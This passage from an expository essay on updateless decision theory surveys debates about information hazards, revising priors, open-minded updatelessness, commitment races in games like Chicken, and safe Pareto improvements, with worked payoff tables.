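Soto was more worried about what other agents would do. Some might still see a benefit in committing before they calculate, and might use those commitments to exploit an agent that updates on every calculation. He would follow the commenter's rule if he were very sure that everyone else did and could deter exploitation. He thought this unlikely, because agents may start from very different priors and bind themselves early. The commenter didn't see why it would matter if some other agents were updateless about mathematics.

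Soto also objected to the substitute. An agent that binds itself before it calculates has to choose the terms when it has hardly thought about the subject, so it may bind itself to something bad. The commenter agreed that he was giving up some value, but preferred that to the mess of being updateless about mathematics.

According to Soto, Daniel Herrmann recommends updating on everything and no longer talking about what would have happened otherwise. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes an approach that lets the agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on its evidence. Soto doesn't think this removes the trade-off. He thinks it helps to find out which partial commitments look safe given what we now believe.

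### Is an updateless agent immune to harmful information?

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Soto's description of updateless agents as scared to learn. In his view, being updateless is what protects an agent from being harmed by information. When the agent learns something, it responds as its past self would have wanted in that branch, so it never needs to remain ignorant.

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of such an agent, called Fiona. She sees that the second transparent box is full. Like an agent using UDT 1.0, she uses this observation only to identify which question she is answering. When she imagines her decision procedure returning "take both", she imagines a world in which the predictor foresaw this and probably showed her an empty box instead. She therefore takes one box, and is no worse off for having seen inside.

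The participant who had proposed the sandbox turned this into a way to repair an agent's policy. He argued that an agent can always act as it would have without the information. So if it calculates that a free observation would lower its expected payoff, it must be going to misuse that observation in some branch. It should find that branch and change its policy there. With the coin under the cup, this means resolving to say yes on tails.

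Yudkowsky allowed one exception, for an agent that someone else punishes just for having learned something. He added that anyone who punished an agent this way would have to be perverse and would lose by it. This seems too narrow. Ben refuses to share harvests with Ann because she has seen the flood forecast, but he is only protecting himself. Even a perfectly updateless Ann can't prevent his refusal unless he knows her policy.

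Soto agreed with most of Yudkowsky's reply. He conceded that he had perhaps been unfair in describing updateless agents as scared, and that such an agent would be willing to learn anything if it could work out from its prior how to use the result. But he thought the difficulty remained in another form, because the agent still has to decide in advance which of its actions may depend on which facts, and it may decide badly. Others may be able to exploit an action that depends on a fact, but an agent that ignores the fact may miss a chance to respond well. No rule settles this for every prior, so two updateless agents with different priors may ignore different things.

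He also concluded that if no information can harm an agent, it never gains from being able to bind itself, since it already does whatever it would have bound itself to do. Soto is fairly sure that only a completely updateless agent meets this standard. An agent that updates on even a few facts gives up some of its protection. But he thinks complete updatelessness is a bad idea because such an agent can never reconsider its prior.

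The two sides partly judge the agent by different standards. Judged by its own prior, an updateless agent loses nothing by looking, except in cases such as Ann's or a spoiled novel, but it may still do badly in the actual world. Suppose it expects, based on its prior, that Omega's offer is common and ordinary bets on the digit are rare, and it resolves to ignore the digit everywhere except in the quiz. If people then offer it favourable bets on the digit every week, it will keep guessing at an answer it already knows.

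Soto thinks an agent could still notice that facts of certain kinds are usually safe to use, and that this might be enough for many real agents in practice. He mentions unpublished work by a researcher known as Diffractor, which suggests that good updateless policies do well in the long run and may not be very hard to compute. These results assume that the agent meets few "information traps", meaning facts it would have been better off not learning.

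The participant who had proposed the sandbox accepted the distinction between solving the problem for one prior and solving it for all of them. He was still surprised that an agent with no reason to bind itself could get predictably bad results. Soto replied that the results wouldn't be predictably bad from the agent's own prior, since the agent always does what looks best according to that prior.

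## What if the policy was chosen on a poor prior?

An updateless agent judges its policies by the same prior throughout its life, so new evidence never removes a mistake from that prior. This does no lasting harm in problems like the umbrella one, because the best policy is to act on the evidence, and the agent corrects a bad guess about the weather as fast as an updating agent would. It can cause trouble when the prior links one branch to another, because a possibility the agent has since ruled out can still affect what it does.

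### Omega comes back every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an agent that has paid Omega $100 after the coin landed tails. A week later, Omega asks for another $100 because of the same toss and says it will ask every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated what the agent would do after tails and given it $10,000 for every week the simulated agent paid.

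An updateless agent pays every time, because each week's payment is worth $4,950 under its prior. Demski assumes that every dollar is worth the same to the agent, and discounts later weeks so that the total stays finite. After two years the agent has paid $10,400 and received nothing. Demski expects many readers who would happily pay at first to feel foolish by the hundredth week. For readers who wouldn't feel foolish, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi, and Omega uses the same digit every week.

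Wei Dai replied that the updateless behaviour seemed fine to him. Another reader in the discussion of Demski's essay compared the case to a single visit in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. A third would pay every week on the coin but leaned towards never paying on the digit. Demski later conceded that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition. The replies seem right, because the agent learns nothing new about the coin between the first week and the hundredth, so anyone who objects to the hundredth payment should also object to the first.

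### Lizard World

Demski has a better argument, about where the agent's prior comes from. In the thought experiment, the coin is fair and the agent believes it is. A more realistic agent has to learn about the world before it can recognise Omega's offer. To conclude that such an agent pays, Demski says, we have to assume that it has already learned a fair amount, has good evidence that it faces this very problem, and has nothing else in its prior that would sway its policy. He finds the last assumption implausible.

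Suppose the agent's prior left open whether it would find itself on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy matches what an updating agent would do. If Lizard World has a prior probability of *ε* and the lizards' reward is worth *R* dollars, and if Omega is certain to make its offer on Earth, a policy of refusing Omega is better when

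*ε* × *R* > (1 − *ε*) × 4,950

In Demski's example *ε* is ½, so any reward above $4,950 is enough. If *ε* were one in a million, the lizards would have to offer about $5 billion, but a hypothesis can include a reward of any size. Since *ε* is a prior probability, it stays the same when the agent sees that it is on Earth, so the agent still refuses Omega because of a reward offered by lizards it knows it will never meet.

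The possibility of No-mega, the predictor who rewards refusers, raised the same difficulty for Nesov's problem. Defenders of UDT answered that the problem stipulates that no such predictor exists, but an agent that has to learn which world it is in can't rely on a stipulation. It needs a broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, including many strange ones.

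Dai objected that ordinary Bayesians have this trouble too. Someone who updates might start with a high probability that a god, who otherwise never intervenes, will reward her after death for not eating apples, and she will then avoid apples all her life. Dai asked why a reasonable prior wouldn't solve both problems by giving such beings a low probability.

Demski agreed that the point was important but thought that UDT was in a worse position. An updating agent has several defences against the god of apples: evidence can lower the god's probability, a prior that favours simple hypotheses may give the god a low probability from the start, and a teacher can correct the agent's estimates of what its acts are worth. Demski thinks none of these works against the lizards. Their prior probability doesn't change when the agent sees evidence or learns what its acts are worth on Earth. Simplicity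 doesn't count heavily against them either, since a short description that never mentions Earth can cover lizards who reward conduct in many worlds.

Dai's god never intervenes, so no evidence the woman could gather in this life counts against him, and she depends on her prior as much as an updateless agent does. But the lizards still affect the updateless agent's policy even when it has conclusive evidence that it isn't in their world, and nothing comparable happens to someone who updates. Dai also doubted that learning was the real issue. He thought working out what our priors should be was a task for philosophy.

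Another reader pointed out that for every world that rewards an act there may be one that punishes it, so the two cancel. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case when he wrote that an updateless agent with a broad prior will probably not learn. But he still expected the rewards and punishments not to cancel exactly. He thought that unless someone designs the prior to prevent it, there will probably be many situations in which remote possibilities influence the agent more than what it knows about its own branch.

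### Can an updateless agent also learn?

Demski proposes two conditions that might make an updateless agent learn. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, P₁ the same prior updated on its first observation, P₂ on its first two, and so on. An agent satisfies one of them, "Learning-UDT", if for every *n* there is a time after which all its decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ. This is possible only if the same decisions eventually maximise expected utility under both the agent's original prior and its later beliefs.

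In the weekly mugging, paying forever is best under P₀, but refusing is best under any beliefs that include the result of the toss. The two always disagree, so nothing the agent does can satisfy the condition. An agent can satisfy it only if its prior limits how much one branch can depend on another.

Under the other condition, "Eventual Learning", the agent decides at time *t* using the beliefs P_f(*t*), where f(*t*) may lag far behind *t* but must grow without limit. Demski had used a similar device for mathematical facts in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. Suppose the lag is 100 weeks. If Omega keeps asking about a toss from week 1, the agent pays for 100 weeks, $10,000 in total, and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because the beliefs it uses never include the latest toss, though they eventually include evidence from 100 weeks earlier that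 Omega is honest and that Lizard World isn't real.

Demski doesn't claim that a rational agent must satisfy Eventual Learning, and he has an imaginary critic argue against it. The critic says that an updateless agent passes up the best act in its own branch only when it has a good reason, and that Eventual Learning makes it ignore good reasons. Demski answers that a reason supplied by the prior is good only if the prior is good. The critic also says that anyone who limits the links between branches in the prior must explain why reality limits them too, or else is advising people to be deluded. Demski concedes, at least for now, that reality doesn't rule out Lizard World or the weekly mugging.

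The critic's remaining point is that an agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would not rewrite itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some basic results of that kind.

Martín Soto held, as in his own essay, that there is no way round the trade-off between learning and staying updateless. Demski thought that an agent which met the same offer many times could accept it some of the time, and so get part of the benefit without giving up too much in any one branch. He gives a small example in which Omega will ask five times about one toss and the agent starts with $500. Instead of its expected money, the agent maximises the product of what it would have on tails and on heads:

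| Times the agent pays | Money on tails | Money on heads | Product, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.20 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.10 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, whereas one that maximised expected money under the prior would pay all five times. The product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, with the two branches as the bargainers. Demski assumes that each branch would have $0 if they failed to agree. The result depends heavily on that assumption, because an agent that refused to pay would keep $500 on tails. If $500 is the fallback, the tails branch loses money with every payment and has no reason to agree to any. Demski calls the bargaining idea hand-wavy, and suggests that the branches might accept some muggings as part of a larger bargain.

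A later reviewer of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* agrees with Soto on the main point, that nobody can be perfectly updateless and also learn, because learning means eventually relying on something like updated probabilities. The reviewer prefers to keep to the prior about physics and learn about mathematics, and expects a formal version of this to imply something like Eventual Learning, but hasn't proved it.

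### Puppies, rainbows and nosy neighbours

A poor prior can also stop an agent from learning what it ought to value. In *Geometric UDT*, Demski gives the example of a superintelligent machine whose builders know that people value either puppies or rainbows, but not which. The builders give each possibility a probability of ½. In rainbow-world, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and puppies are worth nothing. In puppy-world, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and rainbows are worth nothing. The machine can identify its world within three seconds of starting up.

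The updateless machine learns what people value just as its builders hoped, because its policy can depend on what it observes. Making whatever people turn out to value is worth ½ × 90 + ½ × 100 = 95 on average, compared with 50 for always making rainbows and 45 for always making puppies.

That calculation assumes that each hypothesis about human values concerns only the world in which it is true. Diffractor noticed that some hypotheses don't stay within their own world, and called them "nosy neighbours". On a nosy version of the puppy hypothesis, if people value puppies, they also value the puppies that the machine would have made had people valued rainbows. Suppose both hypotheses are nosy and give the other world as much weight as their own:

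| The machine's policy | Neither hypothesis is nosy | Both are nosy |
|---|---|---|
| Puppies in both worlds | 45 | 90 |
| Rainbows in both worlds | 50 | 100 |
| What people value in each world | 95 | 95 |
| The opposite in each world | 0 | 95 |

Making rainbows in both worlds is now worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, for an average of 100. This beats following the evidence, so the updateless machine makes rainbows even when it can see that people want puppies.

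Demski finds it hard to rule out caring about a world that isn't real, though it may sound like nonsense. If mathematical statements have definite truth values, mathematics contains descriptions of both worlds, and a utility function can depend on those descriptions. Someone already has values of this kind if they care about patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical system that evolves step by step on a grid, whether or not anyone ever runs it. Beliefs can have the same effect without such values. For instance, Omega might exist in puppy-world, simulate rainbow-world there, and create or destroy real puppies depending on what the machine does in the simulation.

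Demski's remedy is the bargaining procedure he applied to logical coins, which leaves no hypothesis worse off than it would be with an updating machine. Here an updating machine gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Making more rainbows would mean making fewer puppies, so no change helps both hypotheses, and the machine chosen by bargaining makes whatever people value. Its average falls from 100 to 95, but it never leaves puppy-lovers with nothing.

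One reader thought that making rainbows everywhere was the right answer. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed, provided that the even odds mean people want some of each. If the odds instead describe uncertainty about a definite truth, he argued, rainbows everywhere would be an avoidable disaster for people who actually love puppies. He added that his procedure is better by people's true values, whatever those are. That claim is too strong for this example, because people with nosy rainbow values get 200 from rainbows everywhere and only 100 from his procedure. The procedure does guarantee that the outcome under each hypothesis is at least as good as an updating machine would achieve.

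Another reader proposed changing the machine's preferences so that it wants its output to match the values it observes where it is, and doesn't try to make the outcome right across all worlds. This would work if human values aren't nosy, but Demski suspects that they may be. His own procedure fails when the prior contains two exactly opposite hypotheses. Whatever helps one hurts the other, so no policy can improve on the updating machine for both, and the procedure gives no reason to prefer a policy that would help all the other hypotheses.

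### Revising the prior without updating

Demski makes a parallel argument about beliefs. Suppose we want a machine to act on the human prior, and we have narrowed that prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. The machine can work out which candidate is correct. We would surely want it to do that and then use the correct prior, rather than keep choosing policies by an even mixture of the two. Demski thinks we are in the same position as the machine, since we are still working out which prior we endorse.

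Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author known as SMK had developed a theory for such revisions in a July 2023 essay, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*. They are mainly concerned with possibilities the agent has never thought of. A board-game player who is uncertain whether her opponent will attack can assign that a probability, but she has none for a rule she doesn't know exists. When she discovers the rule in the middle of a game, her awareness grows. Conditionalization can't handle this, because if she was certain that either X or Y was true and then thinks of Z, which excludes both, it forces her to give Z a probability of zero.

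A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its policy. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have started with, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now, and follows the policy that is best by that prior. It may also revise its prior when it finds better principles for setting priors. It still doesn't condition on ordinary evidence, such as how a coin landed.

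The essay illustrates this with a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or "dare" (drive straight on). Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first, and she sees that move before making hers. With illustrative payoffs, Alice gets 1 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal opponent dares only if Alice would respond by swerving, so she plans to dare whatever she sees and expects the opponent to swerve.

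Instead, the opponent dares. It now occurs to Alice for the first time that some opponents may be "crazy" and dare whatever she does. Let *q* be the probability that she thinks she should have given to a crazy opponent before the game began:

| Alice's policy on seeing the opponent dare | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy opponent | Expected value if *q* = 0.1 | Expected value if *q* = 0.3 |
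|---|---|---|---|---|
| dare | 1 | −10 | −0.1 | −2.3 |
| swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An open-minded Alice swerves if *q* is above 2/11, or about 0.18. If *q* is 0.1, she drives on, even though her opponent has just dared and a crash is now certain. She has changed her prior to include crazy opponents but hasn't conditioned it on the move she saw. An agent that updated on that move would swerve whatever *q* was.

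### Optimal or unexploitable

Now suppose *q* is 0.3. A normal opponent can foresee that if he dares, Alice will think of crazy opponents and swerve, so he dares and she gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have gotten 1. The essay calls an agent exploitable if an adversary can gain in this way by making it aware of something.

The essay defines two open-minded versions of updatelessness. In the first, the agent always follows the policy that is best by its revised prior, even if this makes it exploitable. In the second, it does the same unless that would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

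With *q* at 0.3, Alice can't satisfy both standards. Swerving lets a normal opponent exploit her, while daring makes her unexploitable but lowers her expected value from −1 to −2.3. So no rule can guarantee in every problem that an agent is unexploitable and also follows the policy that is best under its revised prior. Macé and his co-authors prefer the first version because they think the second gives too much importance to avoiding exploitation. Under Alice's revised prior, the benefit of avoiding crashes with crazy opponents outweighs what she loses to normal ones.

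One reader objected that Alice gives up value whenever she abandons a commitment. The reader argued that if she suspects her picture of her opponents is incomplete, she should from the start give some probability to a catch-all hypothesis that her specific ones are all wrong. The essay's defenders agreed that she should do this and that it would prevent some bad commitments. But the catch-all doesn't settle whether, once she has thought of a specific type of opponent, she should judge her plan by her old prior or by a better one.

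Daniel Kokotajlo, who had written about agents that race to commit first, was worried about manipulation. Someone who knows that an agent is open-minded can threaten it in a way it had never thought of. The agent's awareness grows, it revises its prior, and it gives in. The defenders replied that an agent aware of such threats from the start would also have wanted to give in, so others could only make it aware of things it would have wanted to know. Kokotajlo wasn't satisfied, because the same is true of anyone who gives in to ordinary threats, and people threaten them because they give in. His objection shows that open-mindedness doesn't protect an agent from manipulation, though the first version of the theory included no claim that it would.

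Alice's choice depends on *q*, and the theory has no rule for setting it. If she gives equal probability to each type of opponent, *q* is ½ and she swerves. If she thinks about how crazy opponents might have evolved, she may arrive at a much lower figure and drive on. A popular principle called reverse Bayesianism requires her to preserve the ratios between her old probabilities. If she thought an opponent twice as likely to be patient as hasty, she should still think so after adding the crazy type. But the principle doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and critics note that discovering it can be evidence about the old possibilities.

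Soto raised a more basic doubt in reply to Demski. Which prior an agent endorses is one more fact about the world, and someone might punish the agent for changing its policy in response to that fact, as Omega punishes it for responding to the coin. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen, as long as the resulting theory would still behave fairly sensibly if it did. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he last edited in May 2026, still says the approach "seeks to combine" the advantages of updating and not updating.

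### Thin priors

An agent would have less need to revise its prior if it could start with one that contained very little information but allowed for everything the agent might later learn. In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen calls this a thin prior, a colleague's term, and asks whether one exists for mathematical facts. Before an agent calculates a digit, it cares about what would happen if the digit were odd and if it were even. Afterward it cares only about the true case, so its goals have in effect changed, and the earlier agent has a reason to constrain the later one's choices.

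A thin prior would prevent this. The agent could spend more time working out what the prior implies without the prior's probabilities shifting towards the true answers. The prior would still have to predict the results of different policies, and the policies would have to be able to use whatever the agent calculates later. Logical inductors don't meet these requirements, because their betting programs calculate the digits and move the prices without the agent choosing to update on them.

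Benson-Tilsen distinguishes a thin prior from a merely small one. A small prior is a crude set of beliefs that the agent calculates once and then uses to decide what to calculate next. An agent with a small prior might be stable, but we could say only that it does whatever looked best at one early moment. He allows a thin prior to contain some mathematics from the start. The agent would then refuse to pay Omega when the offer depends on those facts. This would do no harm, because the agent already knows the facts and so never changes its goals by learning them.

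He also suspects the question may have no purely mathematical answer, because it may be partly a matter of judgement what would follow if a digit were different. Demski reported in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that nobody had found anything like a thin prior. He suggested giving up the fixed prior and having the agent learn to be updateless, by specifying how it should come to handle problems like Omega's as it gains experience.

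## What happens when several agents each avoid learning about the others?

In most of the problems so far, only one agent tries to choose its policy first. Omega responds by a fixed rule, and Alice's normal opponent in Chicken gives way once he foresees that she won't. The difficulty comes when the other agent also wants to choose its policy before learning anything.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their situation came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards because they give in to any threat they believe. When two of them meet, the one that commits first gets its way, so each wants to commit as soon as it can.

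### Throwing out the steering wheel

Suppose Cara and Dan are driving towards each other. If one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 3. If they crash, each gets −10.

If Cara waits to see what Dan does and then makes her best reply, she will never crash, because she will swerve whenever he keeps going. But if Dan knows this, he can throw his steering wheel out of the window while she is watching, and she will swerve and get −1. He would gain nothing by doing this if he knew that she couldn't see him. Knowing his move is therefore an information hazard for her.

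She could instead throw out her own wheel first. Let *y* be the probability that Dan hasn't committed yet and will swerve when he sees that she has. If a driver who waits always ends up swerving, then

EU(commit) = 3*y* − 10(1 − *y*) = 13*y* − 10

EU(wait) = −1

Committing is better when *y* is above 9/13, or about 0.69. If Cara puts *y* at 0.8, she expects a payoff of 0.4 from committing and throws out her wheel. If Dan also puts *y* at 0.8, he throws out his at the same moment and they crash, even though each followed the policy that was best under their own prior.

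Their priors were bad, since each gave a probability of only 0.2 to something that was bound to happen. But Cara would have to learn more about Dan to correct her prior, and she committed early to not doing so.

Whether the drivers crash also depends on what they expect from waiting. Suppose that if both wait, they can toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 1 to each on average. If *y* is now the probability that the other driver waits unless he sees a commitment, waiting is worth *y* − (1 − *y*) = 2*y* − 1, and committing is better only when *y* is above 9/11, or about 0.82. At *y* = 0.8, both drivers wait and don't crash.

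### Why thinking can count as learning

Kokotajlo explains that each agent learns about the others on its own timeline and gives in to whatever commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. It can learn of a commitment by predicting it before the other agent makes it, so committing first doesn't necessarily mean committing earlier by the clock.

Soto points out that an agent can learn about its opponent just by thinking about incentives. Suppose Cara starts with *y* at 0.8 and spends another minute thinking. She notices that Dan has the same payoffs as she does, that anyone who starts at 0.8 will commit, and that Dan has therefore probably committed. Her estimate of *y* drops to 0.3. Committing is now worth −6.1, so she swerves. If Dan can foresee that she will think this far, he can commit safely. She would have done better, according to her initial beliefs, to throw out her wheel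 without the extra minute of thought.

An agent with more computing power can do worse. In the discussion of *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, one participant described an agent that tries to prove what each of its actions would lead to and picks the one with the best guaranteed result. Another asked what a human should do in Chicken against such an agent if it could fully simulate the human. The human should keep going, because the agent will prove that the human won't swerve and will then swerve itself. The first participant had hoped that the agent could deter this by crashing into anyone who had become reckless in order to exploit it. To do that, the agent would have to disregard its own proof about what the opponent will do, which requires updatelessness about mathematics.

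### Separate veils of ignorance

Demski argues in the same essay that UDT gives an agent an advantage over opponents that update but no good way to deal with other updateless agents. An opponent that updates has to respond to whatever policy the agent has chosen. When two updateless agents meet, each wants to choose before looking at the other but also wants to know how the other will respond. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision." Choosing a policy is more complicated than choosing an act, yet each agent has to do it with less thought in order to choose early.

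Two outcomes of Chicken are equilibria, meaning that neither driver would gain by changing only their own choice: Cara swerves and Dan keeps going, or the reverse. Either one avoids a crash, but the drivers have to aim for the same one, a problem called equilibrium selection. Drivers who update can rely on experience, such as knowing that people around here give way to the right. Demski notes that most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium have them play the game repeatedly, in reality or in their imaginations, and adjust as they learn. Repeated play doesn't guarantee a good result, because a repeated game usually has many equilibria, some of them bad for everyone.

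Some moral philosophers ask what rules people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position in society they will have. An updateless agent can use a similar veil to coordinate with itself because all its branches share one prior. Two copies of the same agent can solve Wei Dai's problem with the numbers 1 and 2 because they pick the same map.

Cara and Dan have separate veils. Her prior may make it seem obvious that the heavier car goes first, while his makes it seem obvious that the northbound car does. If her car is heavier and his is northbound, both keep going. Neither can check which rule the other has chosen without looking past the veil. Demski thinks people's priors are similar in practice because they have long lived in the same world and learned much the same things about it. If agents set aside what they have learned, there is no reason to expect their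 starting points to match. He suggests that veils carefully built from experience might match better, but he isn't sure this would be enough.

*Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a post from March 2026, is about agents that trade without ever interacting, each relying on what it can work out about the other. A commenter similarly says that choosing a policy updatelessly is the best way to use coordination that already exists, for example between one person's different possible situations, but doesn't create it between agents that had never thought about each other. To create it, the commenter proposes a shared contract, a program that every signatory allows to influence its behaviour. Signing may itself involve updating, but the program can then choose one policy for all the signatories, taking into account who has signed. This assumes that the agents can find the same contract, so they still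 have to coordinate on which one to sign.

### Refusing to look

A commitment only influences people who know about it. One of Kokotajlo's readers therefore suggested that Cara could wear a blindfold. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out their steering wheel.

Kokotajlo answered that the blindfold is also a kind of commitment, since the driver wearing it has to act on her prior and hopes the other driver will notice. Like Alice's face-down card, a blindfold helps only if the other driver knows about it, and a driver who wrongly assumes the other isn't wearing one can still crash.

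In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could resist influence by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a slight overlap in demands from turning into a disaster if both sides race to commit.

### Commitments with conditions

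An agent can also avoid committing blindly by making its commitment depend on what it learns later. One reader suggested that an agent commit now to a procedure for future negotiations. It would first agree with its partner on a description of the world, then apply a particular standard of fairness to it. The agent could keep learning about the world without losing its bargaining position.

The two sides still have to choose compatible standards. Kokotajlo imagines two machines that each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its limit. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

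We can see how this might happen by having them divide ten tonnes of grain, of which the first machine can use all ten tonnes and the second at most five. If they don't agree, both get nothing. Maximising the product of their shares, as in Nash's theory, gives them five tonnes each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have received:

| Standard | First machine | Second machine |
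|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.67 | 3.33 |

If each machine insists on the standard that favours it, together they demand 11.67 tonnes. Both standards are respectable, so each machine can sincerely believe that the other's demand is unfair.

An agent could add exceptions to its commitment, such as "unless the other side has a good reason to use a different standard". Kokotajlo replies that thinking of the right exceptions takes time, during which the agent may realise that a certain type of opponent will threaten it whatever it commits to. If the agent then makes an exception for that type, it has given in.

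Another proposal is to require a delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can withdraw after seeing what the others announced. This could prevent some crashes if everyone adopted it, but it would start new races over who withdraws.

### Punishing people who commit in order to exploit

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. Suppose he and another person are dividing $10, and he thinks $5 each is fair. The other person demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing if he refuses. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand would then earn the other person slightly less than $5 on average, so they couldn't gain by making it, however early they committed.

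If the second machine used this rule when the first demanded 6.67 tonnes, it would agree just under three times in four. The first machine would average just under 5 tonnes and the second about 2.5. An honest disagreement about fairness would still waste a quarter of the grain on average, but it wouldn't make war certain.

The participant who proposed a sandbox in the discussion of Soto's essay recommends a similar rule for Chicken, so that no information about other agents is hazardous. Cara would first offer Dan a coin toss, worth 1 to each of them. If she found that he had already thrown out his wheel, she would keep going with some probability *s*. Dan would then expect

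3(1 − *s*) − 10*s* = 3 − 13*s*

This is less than 1 when *s* is above 2/13 (about 0.15). Dan would therefore do better to accept the coin toss, and Cara could safely find out whether he had committed.

The rule works only if Dan foresees it and cares about the result. If he committed without considering how Cara would respond, she gets about −2.4 on average, instead of the −1 she would have got by swerving, and has not deterred him. Dan may have had a sensible reason to commit, such as expecting most people to swerve.

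Soto adds that Dan could use the same argument against Cara. He could adopt a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from his own, and hope that she adjusts to it. Yudkowsky answers that capable agents won't compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other, and that he would simply refuse unfair offers from anyone who tried. Soto agrees that an agent could do this but sees no reason why most would. Wei Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky replies that he doesn't know either, and was only describing properties a solution should have.

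### Making the crash less costly

All these replies are meant to settle who should give way. A safe Pareto improvement leaves that question open and reduces the harm done if nobody gives way. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would have behaved without it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, give the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who may demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. A country that has no army is at the mercy of one that does, so by default both representatives raise armies, and if both demand the desert there is war. The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to value the outcome in which both demand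 the desert as if it were still war:

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs by default | Payoffs as the representatives count them | Payoffs the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| First only | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Second only | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If each would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know these frequencies, because neither is worse off in any row.

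The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The instructions must also be visible and binding, and each country must make its instruction conditional on the other giving the matching one. Otherwise one country could send an army against a neighbour that had none.

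Cara and Dan could apply the same idea by fitting a device that stops both cars just before a crash and leaves each driver with −1. But if they take the device into account, keeping going is worth 3*y* − (1 − *y*) = 4*y* − 1, which is never worse than swerving. Both would then always keep going and get −1 every time. To benefit from the device safely, they have to commit to driving as if a crash still left each of them with −10.

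This is also the main worry in an April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems. An agent may refuse a safe Pareto improvement because it expects the other side to demand more once conflict is less harmful. The parties may also prefer different improvements, which gives them something new to bargain over.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that act through programs that can respond to one another. If the programs' original demands would have led to conflict, the programs "renegotiate" to an outcome that is better for both agents. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that under certain conditions each agent would choose to take part, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. In Chicken, this means each agent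 gets at least −1, compared with −10 in a crash. The agents must commit independently and be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. They must also believe that an opponent who refuses to take part won't bargain harder against those who do.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that drivers may refuse to toss a coin if each expects to win. With the payoffs used here, Cara would rather commit than toss a coin when *y* is above 11/13, or about 0.85. If she and Dan both put *y* at 0.9, each expects 1.7 from committing and turns down the toss.

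In the version of Chicken that Sauerberg and Oesterheld analyse, a crash gives each driver a payoff of −9, and the players write down "dare" or "swerve" before acting. They have already committed to respond to what is written with real actions and payments that move every payoff halfway towards 5. If both write "dare", they swerve together seven times in twelve and crash the other five, which raises their average payoff from −9 to −2. They can't eliminate crashes entirely, because the gaps between the payoffs have to stay in proportion for the players to treat the new game like the old one. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing players to pay each other made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable.

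An agent that commits too early may lose the chance to use any of this. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two systems each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource before either can check what the other has done. If the demands are unconditional, neither successor can renegotiate.

### Would advanced agents all make the same choice?

If all sufficiently capable agents ignored the same information, they might share a veil of ignorance, but Soto thinks most superintelligent agents are unlikely to settle on the same degree of updatelessness. They may start from different priors, and what an agent should commit to depends on how it expects others to respond. An agent can't remove its uncertainty about those responses by learning more game theory, because the other agents will be more sophisticated too.

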